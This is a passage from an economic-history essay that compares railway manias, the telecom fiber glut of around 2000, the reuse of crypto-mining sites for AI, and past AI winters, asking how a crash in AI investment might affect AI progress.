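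Bankruptcy can explain hardly any of the 28%, since so few British companies failed. Competition lowered fares, as did an 1844 law requiring railways to run at least one train a day at a penny a mile.

Railway revenue more than doubled again between 1850 and 1860. About three fifths of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from a longer network and the rest from more revenue per mile. Revenue per mile rose by 32%, while nominal GDP rose by 43%, so a growing economy could have filled the existing lines without low fares. But the railways may themselves have caused some of the economic growth by making coal and other goods cheaper to move. Odlyzko doubts that anyone can determine how much of the Victorian boom was due to railways.

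The American recovery after 1873 gives even less support to the idea that spare capacity was enough. Railroads laid another 74,000 miles in the 1880s, about as much as the whole network in 1877 by Cain's figures. Some of this was overbuilding too, as the Panic of 1893 showed, but companies clearly did not meet the new demand with old track alone.

After the 1893 panic, spare capacity may have helped traffic grow at first. American railroads' earnings rose from $1.3 billion in 1899 to $2.3 billion in 1906. By then they had more freight than they could handle, and the equipment shortage was so bad that many states passed laws about it. Surplus track could no longer explain the growth in traffic, which came from customers having more to ship.

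Better technology also let old track carry more. According to Burns, railroads began in the 1870s to adopt the air brake, which could stop a long train safely. Longer trains let a line carry more freight without new track, much as a better algorithm gets more out of an existing computing cluster. Mileage and revenue figures do not distinguish this effect from rising demand, so they cannot reliably show how much technology contributed.

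Even if overbuilding brought large public benefits, a mania may be a wasteful way to get them. Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and the rest went mostly to consumers. A project can therefore ruin its investors and still be good for everyone else. But the historian William Quinn told Harford that the Mania left Britain with a very inefficiently designed network that still causes problems. Much of continental Europe planned its railways centrally and got a network without a mania.

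### Whether AI progress is more like traffic or construction

British railway revenue grew by about 16% a year from 1845 to 1850 and by just under 8% a year in the following decade. Growth in the length of the network fell much further, from 22% a year to under 5%. After a crash in AI investment, the use of existing models would probably keep growing, but more slowly, as railway revenue did, because owners would have good reason to keep serving paying customers.

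Progress at the AI frontier is more like building railways than running them. In the growth models, fast progress depends on compute that keeps growing, which requires new chips just as a growing network requires new track. American railway construction fell by roughly two thirds to four fifths after 1873 and took eight years to recover. On this comparison, those figures are a much better guide to the pace of AI progress than the fact that the trains kept running.

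The comparison may be too pessimistic, though, because researchers can use an existing cluster to look for better algorithms, whereas running more trains on a line did little to produce better trains. Railways are therefore not a good test of how far such research could make up for missing chips.

In other ways railways had an advantage over AI. People in the 1840s badly needed better transport. Even where roads were good, the price of coal doubled within a dozen miles of the mine. Odlyzko told Harford that he is unimpressed by comparisons with AI, because people at least understood how railways worked and what they were for.

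Track also lasts for decades, so lines built too early could still be used when demand grew. British revenue per mile did not pass its 1845 level until 1856, when the lines from the Mania were still in good use. AI chips lose their value much faster, so a cluster that sat half idle for eleven years would be of little use by the time customers came.

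## The telecom fiber glut after 2000

Telecom companies laid far too much optical fiber in the late 1990s, and investors lost their money. Carriers may never have used much of that fiber, although in the popular account a later generation of internet companies used it at low cost.

### How capacity outran demand

An optical fiber is a thread of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light. It can't carry data until its owner installs lasers and receivers at the ends and amplifiers along the way. Engineers call a fiber with this equipment "lit" and one without it "dark". In 1996 manufacturers began selling equipment for wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), which sends many colors of light down one fiber at once, each carrying its own data.

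Odlyzko estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* that the total length of long-distance fiber in the United States grew about fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while WDM raised the capacity of each fiber about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, although carriers would have had to buy the newest equipment for every fiber to get all of it. Demand grew about fourfold, so the country ended the period with about 125 times as much potential capacity per unit of traffic.

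Internet traffic roughly doubled every year in this period, but at the end of 1997 it used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Phone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, while private lines and similar business services used the other 45% and were growing by 40% a year. Over four years at those rates, 100 units of demand would grow to about 400, with 160 from the internet, 66 from phone calls and 173 from business services.

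Many people in the industry thought internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, its 10 units would have become 100,000 in four years, and total demand would have risen about 1,000-fold. Even 500 times the old capacity would have been too little, so anyone who believed the claim had good reason to keep building.

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days came mainly from executives at UUNET, the internet subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T during the boom, was among the first to question it. In *Internet growth myths*, he accepts that it was roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when the web attracted a mass audience. But if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Actual traffic was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month.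 To reach the higher figure, every American internet user would have had to receive five megabits per second, day and night, when most people still had modems about 180 times slower, based on a figure from CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet.

*Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, traces how the claim spread. A 1997 white paper quoted UUNET's chief scientist, the Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998, and analysts and journalists then treated it as an official statistic. People familiar with UUNET said it routinely counted capacity as traffic.

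Engineers at the large networks knew that internet traffic was growing more slowly than claimed, but they said little in public. Odlyzko's *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010), a post to a mailing list of network engineers, summarizes the reasons several of them gave. Some didn't want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders, and the claim also helped engineers get money for new equipment. Late in 2000, Odlyzko persuaded managers at AT&T's internet business that traffic was only doubling each year. Many of them seemed disappointed, even though their own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant they were gaining market share.

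Even a company that forecast traffic accurately could fail. According to *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Odlyzko, 2023), Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, had planned on traffic doubling each year, but rivals that expected much faster growth laid competing cables. Global Crossing also expanded into networks on land, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion in debt.

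### The bust

Shares in American makers of communication equipment fell by 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, erasing $793 billion in market value, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Shares in long-distance companies fell by 65%. In July 2002 WorldCom became the largest American company to go bankrupt up to that time.

The price of bandwidth fell just as steeply. Light Reading, a trade publication, reported that a year's lease of a 155-megabit circuit between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million early in 2000. Beckert (2002), in *Bandwidth price collapse*, put the price two years later at $190,000, or 89% less. Dreazen's figure, an average fall of 65% a year, implies a drop of about 88% over two years.

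As with the American railroads, bankruptcy left the capacity in place and threatened to prolong the price war. Beckert expected some carriers to emerge from bankruptcy with networks that had cost them a tenth of what they would have paid to build their own.

Customers kept buying telecom services. The Dallas Fed reports that worldwide telecom revenue rose by about 8% in 2001. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* concludes that equipment suppliers suffered a crash but telecom services did not. *After the telecommunications bubble*, a paper from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, finds that the effects were severe for equipment suppliers and technology firms but relatively small for the wider economy.

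### What the 97% figure measured

People often say that 97% of the fiber lay dark after the crash. At least two different estimates seem to have fed this claim.

In March 2001 Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, estimated that traffic used an average of 3% of the available capacity in the United States. In Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), the bank's analysts defended the number but not the conclusions that others drew from it. The figure measured traffic as a share of the capacity of working equipment, so it didn't show how many fibers were dark. The bank's study also estimated that 35% of fiber was lit (Hardy, *Is too much fiber not enough?*, 2002).

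An average of 3% is also less extreme than it sounds, because networks need enough capacity for their busiest moments. One of the analysts had heard that data traffic could reach 20 times its average, and he estimated that a typical network kept about 40% of its capacity in reserve in case a cable failed. Average use had been only about 15% in the late 1980s, so 3% was a fifth of the earlier level. The national average also combined busy routes with nearly empty ones.

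The other estimate came from TeleGeography, a research firm. Dreazen reports it as 2.7% of installed fiber in use, but the figure may have been a share of potential capacity. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) gives a later TeleGeography estimate that 10% of fibers carried traffic and that carriers had lit 10% of the channels on those fibers. On those numbers, 99% of potential capacity was unused.

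Some dark fiber is normal. Digging a trench and paying for the right to dig cost much more than the glass, so it makes sense to bury spare strands. Hardy cites a manufacturer's estimate that networks have historically lit 30 to 60% of their fiber. Merrill Lynch's 35% would be within that range, while TeleGeography's 10% would be far below it.

Trade analysts had a good case against the 97% figure, but some others in the industry denied the glut altogether. According to eWeek, the consulting firm TeleChoice studied 22 routes between large American cities and found a glut on only four. In 2002 the fiber maker OFS Fitel predicted a shortage by the following winter. OFS took Merrill Lynch's new estimate that average use was 10.7% of capacity and assumed that peak use was ten times as high, or 107%.

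OFS Fitel had fiber to sell, and Merrill Lynch thought peak traffic was only five or six times the average, which gives 54 to 64%. The calculation also ignored dark fiber and unlit channels. A carrier running short on a busy route could usually light another channel without burying a new cable, so TeleChoice's busy routes and TeleGeography's enormous surplus could both exist. By February 2003, Laser Focus World reported that announcements of new cables had virtually stopped.

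### Did cheap fiber make the later internet possible?

Falling prices did make a difference. In 2002 Odlyzko calculated the cost of supplying each broadband user with an average of 20 kilobits per second, twice what they were using. On the route between Los Angeles and New York, that capacity would have cost about $19 a month per user at the lease price of early 2000, and about $2 at the 2002 price. If long-distance bandwidth had stayed as expensive as in 2000, home internet service might have been much less attractive.

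But prices would have fallen even without the overbuilding. Beckert notes that newer networks cost less per bit, and many carriers had planned for prices to drop by at least 10% a year. Odlyzko estimates that capacity grew 500-fold, with WDM multiplying it by roughly 100 and the extra fiber by roughly 5. A company that had laid only as much fiber as it needed could still have used WDM.

Some of the assets did pass to stronger owners, as in the popular account. Dreazen reports that a group led by Warren Buffett put $500 million into the carrier Level 3, which used the money to begin buying weaker rivals. Many undersea cables also had room for more traffic. Carriers were using 2.7 of the 12.3 terabits per second that cables across the Atlantic could have carried.

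Cheap bandwidth did not make traffic grow faster. According to Laser Focus World, American internet traffic doubled in 2001 and grew by 85% in 2002, as prices were collapsing. Odlyzko had found a similar pattern on the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, where traffic grew by no more than about 100% a year however much capacity the network added. Growth might have slowed more if prices had stayed high.

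The main obstacle was the "last mile", the connection from the network to a home or office. Odlyzko estimated that carrying all the internet traffic on American long-distance networks would cost about $2 billion a year at 2002 prices. Customers other than households were spending about $15 billion a year on internet connections, so free long-distance transport would have cut their bills by at most 13%. According to the Dallas Fed, companies spent $90 billion on fiber-optic cable between 1997 and 2001 but did little to improve local connections, partly because of regulation. While wholesale bandwidth prices collapsed, consumers were paying 14% more for telecom services than in 1998.

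In his 2023 post, Odlyzko wrote that carriers seem never to have used much of the fiber from around 2000, because better fiber came on the market. This was his impression from conversations with people in the industry, and he asked the mailing list for solid data. People in the industry had expected this. Hardy reported in 2002 that some installed fiber needed extra equipment to carry 10 gigabits per second on a channel and would probably be useless at 40. The same year, operators shut down TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber cable, because a single channel on the newest cables carried about 18 times as much data as all of TAT-8.

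Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, calls the roughly $100 billion that went into long-distance fiber a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. Carriers often buried four conduits but pulled fiber through only one, and Odlyzko believes that in at least some cases they later used the empty conduits for new generations of fiber. Much of the lasting benefit may therefore have come from trenches and rights of way, while the fiber itself became obsolete.

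### What happened to research

Before the crash, fiber technology was improving very quickly. Early in 1998, Lucent's Bell Labs sent one terabit per second over 400 kilometers in an experiment. Three years later, Alcatel sent three terabits per second over 7,380 kilometers, about 18 times as far, according to Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*.

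Then the companies that made the equipment cut their staff. Layoffs announced in 2001 came to 52% of the workforce at Nortel, 40% at Lucent and 30% at Corning, according to the Dallas Fed. JDS Uniphase, a maker of optical components, shrank to less than half its peak size. Lucent's revenue fell 69%, from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, according to Tunguz, an investor who compares Lucent with the AI chip maker Nvidia. If Lucent had kept spending the same share of revenue on research, its research budget would also have fallen by 69%.

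These figures probably exaggerate how much research was lost. The companies also dismissed factory workers and salespeople, and Lucent sold businesses whose staff could keep working under a new owner. One of these businesses became part of OFS Fitel, the company that predicted a fiber shortage.

Attendance at the main optical fiber conference, another rough measure, rose from 10,206 in 1999 to 37,806 in 2001, then fell to 15,023 in 2003. In 2012 it was 11,617, slightly above the 1999 level. The field seems to have lost most of the people who joined during the boom but kept its earlier core. Attendance is a poor count of researchers, though, since investors came during the boom and many people in 2002 came to look for jobs.

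Fiber researchers also lost customers for their inventions. Laser Focus World reported in 2003 that the Japanese phone company NTT was essentially the only buyer of equipment that used an additional range of wavelengths. Few other carriers wanted more channels when most of their existing ones were unused. Alcatel's record had already been far beyond what anyone needed in 2001, according to Hecht. Weak demand could therefore have slowed the spread of new systems even if researchers still had money and ideas. It also makes patents and product launches hard to interpret, because companies have less reason to develop and protect inventions that nobody is buying.

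A crash in AI investment could harm chip makers in this way, since cheap used chips would compete with their new ones and leave less revenue for designing the next generation. Software progress might suffer less than hardware progress, because a better algorithm is useful to anyone who already has chips.

### Fiber and AI chips compared

Alderson argues in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that the telecom comparison is misleading. AI data centers are already busy, and AI chips become only about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Over four years that is less than a fourfold gain, compared with 100-fold for fiber, so existing AI chips should take longer to become obsolete.

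But software can also raise the capacity of existing machines. Better algorithms make training about 150 times more efficient over four years, at the yearly rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. If running models became more efficient at a similar pace, existing clusters could serve far more customers, which could prolong a glut, as WDM did with fiber.

AI companies could still misjudge demand, as telecom companies did. Data centers take two to three years to build, so companies have to decide how much capacity they need long before they know the demand. Alderson thinks demand could plausibly rise three- to fourfold in three years, or 30- to 50-fold. With a range that wide, companies could overbuild badly even if everyone reported usage honestly.

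A bankrupt AI company's chips would be more like lit fiber than dark fiber, because the company has already bought the expensive electronics, so a new owner could use them almost immediately. But they might be worth keeping for only three to five years, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. The buildings and power connections are more like empty conduits, which a later owner can fill with newer equipment. According to *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the two booms, short-lived hardware makes up more of the cost of AI than it did of fiber, so the buildings and power connections are a smaller part of the investment than the trenches were.

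Shane Greenstein, a Harvard economist, told Transformer that data centers full of AI chips are not good for much else. That matters to a lender looking for any tenant, but not to AI researchers, who want those chips. Cheap compute might also help AI researchers more than cheap fiber helped internet users. In the growth models, a shortage of experiment compute is one of the main limits on AI research, whereas a shortage of long-distance capacity did not hold the internet back.

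A surplus of AI chips would probably run out much sooner than the fiber surplus. Telecom companies had 125 times as much potential capacity per unit of traffic as in 1997. If they paid to light the fiber, traffic could have doubled every year for about seven years before it filled as large a share of that capacity as it had in 1997. Even if a crash left half of all AI chips idle, putting them back to work would only double the compute in use. Training compute has recently been doubling about every six months.

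## Cryptocurrency mining busts and the reuse of chips and power sites

Some cryptocurrency miners owned graphics chips that could do AI work, and many of those chips went up for sale when mining collapsed in 2018 and 2022. Few seem to have been used for AI. Miners' buildings and power connections moved to AI on a large scale, but only years later, when AI companies had the money to pay for them.

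### Graphics cards and single-purpose chips

Cryptocurrency miners use computers to do huge numbers of calculations that secure a currency's record of transactions. In return, they receive new coins, roughly in proportion to the calculations they do. Ethereum miners used GPUs, mostly the same graphics cards people buy to play video games. A GPU can do many kinds of arithmetic, including the kind AI needs.

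Bitcoin miners use chips that mine Bitcoin far more efficiently than GPUs but can't run AI, because they can do only Bitcoin's calculation. Owners who convert a site to AI therefore sell the old machines to other miners or for scrap, according to ABC Money's *Bitcoin Mining Was Supposed to Be Dead, Then AI Compute Changed Everything* (2026).

### The busts of 2018 and 2022

The neocloud CoreWeave began in 2017 as a mining company named Atlantic Crypto. After the first bust, when cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, its founders renamed it and raised money to buy as many GPUs as possible from struggling miners, according to The New York Times' *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025). They were betting that AI would eventually need the chips.

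That took several years. In the meantime, the price of Ethereum's coin soared in 2021 and GPU mining boomed again. Mining still provided 61% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2022, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum, but its post-Merge AI focus now has it* (2025). Many of the chips left over from the first bust probably went back to mining.

Prices fell again in 2022, and on 15 September Ethereum stopped using mining, in an upgrade known as the Merge. In a personal blog post, *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge*, Gregable (2022) estimates that roughly 20 million GPUs had been mining until then, using 23 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. That is an average of 2,600 megawatts, or about 130 watts per GPU.

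Other coins could not absorb all these machines. Each coin pays out a limited amount, so newcomers reduce everyone's share. A source quoted in The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge* put Ethereum at 95% of the total income. If every machine had moved to the remaining coins and their prices had held, each would have earned about a twentieth as much as before. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Miners Are Quickly Dying Less Than 24 Hours After the Merge* (2022) reported within a day of the Merge that the crowding was driving profits down sharply.

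*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) estimates that at least 12% of Ethereum's old mining power was still running in March 2023, although mining had become almost ten times less profitable. Some owners kept mining to speculate, and others did so for the heat from the machines.

Graphics cards had become much cheaper even before the Merge. Many halved in price during 2022 as miners stopped buying new cards and sold old ones, according to PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022). But miners' demand and a worldwide chip shortage had pushed prices unusually high in 2021, so part of the fall was a return to normal.

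### Why few mining cards reached AI

Shortly before the Merge, CoinDesk's *Large Ethereum Miners Look to Cloud Computing, AI Ahead of The Merge* (2022) reported that some of the largest Ethereum miners were planning to move into cloud computing and AI. Two big mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, said publicly that they would reuse their GPUs this way.

There is no reliable count of how many mining cards were reused for AI, but CoreWeave's revenue suggests that even a company known for this kind of reuse did little of it at first. In 2022 CoreWeave earned only $6.1 million from everything other than mining. If all of that came from renting out old mining cards at an assumed 10 cents an hour, which is probably too low, it would equal about 7,000 cards rented all year. At 130 watts each, they would draw less than one megawatt.

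One problem is that gaming cards of the time had little memory, typically 8 to 12 gigabytes, while the A100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, had 40 or 80. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on one 80-gigabyte A100 but must be split across at least six 10-gigabyte gaming cards. Training the model would take several times as much memory.

Chips that share a model also have to exchange data constantly. Mining cards work almost independently, so miners usually connected them with cheap, slow links. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) found that in one mining pool, whose members share their rewards, about three quarters of the mining power came from larger machines, many of which probably had six cards. An AI cluster can connect thousands of times as many. CoreWeave's *Prospectus* for its March 2025 public share sale says that a cluster of 32,000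 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fiber cable and 80,000 connections.

The old cards could still run small models or modest experiments. But the AI boom began within months of the Merge, when used cards were plentiful, and CoreWeave still bought new chips. Its cash spending on investments, mainly equipment, rose from $79 million in 2022 to $3.1 billion in 2023 and $8.7 billion in 2024. At the end of 2024 it ran more than 250,000 GPUs, about 1/80 of the number that had mined Ethereum. If mining cards had been good enough for its customers, it could have bought them for far less.

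### How Core Scientific's mines became AI data centers

Core Scientific mined Bitcoin, so its chips were useless for AI. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (DSHR, 2022) quotes a news report that by October 2022 the company was raising cash through an agreement to sell $100 million of shares. It went bankrupt that December. It emerged from bankruptcy in January 2024 after restructuring about $400 million of debt, according to Value The Markets' *Core Scientific Secures $1 Billion Financing and Transforms Its Business Model*.

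In June 2024 CoreWeave signed a 12-year contract for 200 megawatts of Core Scientific's capacity. Later additions brought the total to about 590 megawatts at six sites, for $10.2 billion over 12 years. Under this arrangement, called colocation, Core Scientific provides the building, power and cooling, and CoreWeave installs its own chips.

CoreWeave needed large sites with electricity, and miners already had them. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025) said that nobody else could offer enough power at that scale. CoreWeave offered to buy all of Core Scientific in July 2025, but the miner was still a separate listed company in November 2026.

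The conversion was slow even with a signed contract. Core Scientific had supplied power to about 350 megawatts of the CoreWeave project by March 2026 and expected to finish by early 2027. Core Scientific (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that it was billing customers for 485 megawatts at the end of September. Workers were still testing about 100 megawatts for CoreWeave, according to CryptoPotato's *Core Scientific to Exit Bitcoin Mining by 2027* (2026).

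Colocation grew from 11% of Core Scientific's revenue in early 2025 to 92% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Core Scientific's AI Business Now Accounts For 92% Of Its Total Revenue* (2026). The company planned to stop mining by the end of 2026.

### What conversion costs

A mining hall has a large power supply but lacks much of what an AI data center needs. *Strom schlägt Coin*, an article in the German financial magazine DAS INVESTMENT, describes mining halls as warehouses with simple air cooling and very little backup equipment. A momentary power dip does little harm to a miner but can ruin a training run that has been going for days. AI customers therefore want power at least 99.98% of the time, which allows less than two hours of downtime a year.

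The heat is also harder to remove. A conventional rack of servers uses 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips uses more than 100. Air can't carry away that much heat, so the owner has to install liquid cooling.

Core Scientific's accounts give a rough idea of the cost. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made capital expenditures of $985.1 million and its billed capacity rose by 90 megawatts, which works out to about $11 million per megawatt before the tenant buys any chips. The true cost could be quite different, because the spending also covered land and unfinished sites, and the company had paid for part of the 90 megawatts in earlier quarters.

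Its 485 megawatts bring in over $700 million a year, or about $1.4 million per megawatt. At that rate, an owner would need nearly eight years to earn back $11 million per megawatt, even before running costs. Few owners would spend that much on a converted mine without a tenant committed for many years.

Mining is a poor alternative. An analyst quoted by DAS INVESTMENT estimated that it generates only $300,000 to $400,000 per megawatt a year. By ABC Money's figures, the average listed miner spent about $80,000 to produce a bitcoin in early 2026, when the price was between $67,000 and $70,000. Costs vary a lot, though. American Bitcoin, a listed miner, reported a cost of $42,100 per coin in the third quarter, according to CryptoPotato.

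Other miners have followed Core Scientific. Keel Infrastructure, formerly Bitfarms, has closed all its American mining sites to convert them for AI, according to Bitcoinist's *Keel Infrastructure Shuts US Bitcoin Mining Sites* (2026), though it still mines in Canada. In November 2025, IREN signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft for capacity at its 750-megawatt campus in Texas. Protos' *Can the pivot to AI save crypto miners?* (2026) reports that Riot was entering a long lease with a leading AI laboratory and that Hut 8 was signing AI leases.

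Much of the capacity in such announcements is not yet running. Core Scientific has agreed to supply about 530 more megawatts at five sites under 15-year contracts with the chip maker AMD. The 485 megawatts it was billing for in September were less than half of the roughly 1,100 megawatts of total leased capacity reported in its second-quarter results (Core Scientific, 2026). Still, 485 megawatts is more than the roughly 360 that supplied all of CoreWeave's data centers at the end of 2024, and hundreds of times more than CoreWeave's old mining cards could have used for AI in 2022.

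### Who would buy after an AI crash?

Miners could sell or lease their sites because AI companies had money that did not depend on cryptocurrency prices. IREN, for example, needed about $5.8 billion of hardware, including 76,000 Nvidia chips, for its contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft agreed to pay 20% of the contract, about $1.9 billion, in advance. After a crash in AI investment, by contrast, many of the companies that know how to use AI chips would be short of money at the same time as the owners trying to sell the chips.

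Hyperscalers are the most obvious buyers because they have other profits to draw on, but most of them would have cut their spending in an investment crash. They might still buy used chips if the price were low enough. Smaller buyers would struggle to buy a whole cluster. Even at a tenth of the original price, IREN's hardware would cost $580 million, far beyond a university department's budget. Smaller users would more likely rent chips by the hour from whoever bought or seized them.

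A buyer would at least have an easier job than the companies that tried to reuse mining cards, because AI chips already have large memories and fast links and sit in buildings with suitable cooling. AI also would not lose most of its income overnight, as GPU mining did in the Merge, because many customers would presumably keep paying to use existing models.

Bitcoin miners could compete for the power but would have no use for the chips. On the figures above, AI hosting rents would have to fall by roughly three quarters before mining brought in as much per megawatt, and miners would still have to buy new mining machines. Mining is therefore unlikely to take much power from AI unless demand for AI compute collapses almost completely.

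Delays in reuse would matter more for AI data centers than they did for mining sites. Core Scientific took almost four years after its bankruptcy to reach 485 megawatts of billed colocation. AI chips left unsold for that long would be near the end of their useful lives, so the buyer would get little more than a site and a power connection. Old sites could make a later recovery in AI investment faster and cheaper, but they would do little for AI progress until that recovery began.

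## Earlier collapses in AI funding

Histories of AI usually describe two "AI winters", from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to the mid-1990s, when funding and enthusiasm for the field fell sharply. The Yale professor Drew McDermott used the term in 1984 to warn colleagues what would happen if AI disappointed its backers. Research that later became important continued through both periods, helped by computers that kept getting cheaper because customers outside AI paid to improve them. After a crash today, those customers would fund much less of the improvement.

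### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill presented it as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the council was the main source of money for British university science, and its head wanted help deciding on requests for AI grants.

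The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council had a narrower purpose, which was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI center in Britain. Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and on how brains work, but opposed funding attempts to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence. Haigh finds it unclear how, or even whether, this attack on one laboratory led to a wider collapse in funding.

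American funding was already changing for other reasons. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Defense Department from supporting basic research without a clear military use. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept its stricter policies. These policies mattered for AI because DARPA, the department's research agency, paid for most American AI research. Basic research fell from about 60% of spending by DARPA's computing office at the start of the 1970s to 42% in 1980. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical results and kept the office's total budget flat.

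Machine translation lost its funding after a critical report in 1966. DARPA moved funds out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, the builder of a mobile robot called Shakey. In 1971 the agency began spending $3 million a year on programs that could understand continuous speech, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). After five years, one program had come close to the goals and may have exceeded them, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. DARPA canceled the planned second phase and did not fund speech research on a large scale again until 1984.

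Even so, Haigh's title may be right. The National Research Council finds that DARPA's money for the three leading university centers did not "even diminish much", although the agency asked for more reports and more tangible results. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure money or discoveries, but this growth suggests that people were not abandoning the field. Haigh suspects that the winter became famous because the cuts fell on a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs.

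### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The second collapse followed a boom in the 1980s, when companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts the computer maker DEC needed for each customer's order. Its first version had 480 rules. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, DEC claimed that XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year.

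Many developers wrote AI programs in a language called Lisp, and new companies sold expensive computers with processors designed to run it. DARPA added to the boom in 1983 with Strategic Computing, a program that was to spend $1 billion over ten years on AI and faster computers. Its planned products included a self-driving vehicle. The National Research Council puts total federal funding for AI research at $106 million in 1984 and $274 million in 1988.

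Then the market for Lisp machines collapsed as companies such as Sun Microsystems sold cheaper, general-purpose workstations. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, went bankrupt, according to the unsigned blog *A History of AI*. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers. They failed outside narrow subjects, and someone had to update their rules whenever products or practices changed. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, an expense few other companies could afford.

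Government funding for AI fell later than the market did. Total federal spending on AI research still rose in 1988, although DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million. DARPA had abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and it later turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather modeling. Its information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

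Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, was lowest around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms*, a third essay by Haigh, published in Communications of the ACM. He finds no sign that established professors left in large numbers or that universities stopped teaching AI. But grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers.

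The collapse was neither complete nor worldwide. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that North American customers were still buying about $250 million of expert systems a year. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What researchers achieved, and who paid

Researchers produced several results during or shortly before the cuts that later AI systems relied on:

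| Result | Period | Who paid or employed the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition based on statistics instead of grammar rules | 1970s and 1980s | DARPA at Carnegie Mellon, then IBM |
| Bayesian networks, which let programs reason with probabilities | Mid-1980s to 1988 | University of California |
| Backpropagation, a way to train neural networks with several layers | Published in *Nature* in 1986 | Universities, partly through psychology departments |
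| Early work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon | 1980s | DARPA |
| Machine translation based on statistics | Late 1980s | IBM |
| Neural networks that read handwritten digits | Mid-1980s to 1996 | Bell Labs, using training data from the US Postal Service |

IBM and Bell Labs could pay for this work because their parent businesses did not depend on AI. IBM wanted new uses for its mainframe computers and did not classify its speech research as AI. Its speech team therefore continued after DARPA canceled its own program in 1976. In an investment crash, by contrast, hyperscalers would mostly be cutting their own AI spending.

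The cuts may have helped research in one way. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in hand-written rules made room for other ideas, including neural networks, which mainstream AI researchers had dismissed. But most of the work in the table began before 1987, so the second winter can't have caused it. We also know only about the projects that survived, and can't count the discoveries that graduate students would have made if they had found a grant.

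Two episodes, one of them disputed, are very little evidence for a general rule. The sums were also tiny. The four largest spenders' planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about 2,700 times what the American government spent on AI research in 1988, before adjusting for inflation. And much of the earlier research needed little compute. A team building an expert system needed human experts' time more than processors, so it could continue on an ordinary computer after its budget shrank, but a laboratory can't test a new idea near frontier scale on one.

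### Why computers kept getting cheaper

Researchers who did need a lot of compute could wait for it. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon with DARPA funding, moved to IBM in 1975. Their program at IBM had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode one sentence on a mainframe. For a five-second sentence, that was about 700 times too slow for live dictation.

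The Bakers later founded a company, Dragon Systems. Late in 1993 they realized that desktop computers would soon be fast enough to recognize continuous speech, so they set up a team to build a product. In 1997 Dragon began selling a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary that ran on personal computers. Better software also helped, but the Bakers had planned their product around hardware that other people were paying to improve.

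During the earlier collapses in AI funding, AI accounted for little of the demand for computers. Even the American government, which had used more than half of the country's computers in the 1950s, used only 5% in 1975, according to Roland and Shiman. Businesses and later households bought most of the rest, and their spending paid for the development of faster chips. Cuts to AI budgets therefore had little effect on the next generation of processors. The fall in hardware prices that ruined the makers of Lisp machines also made research cheaper.

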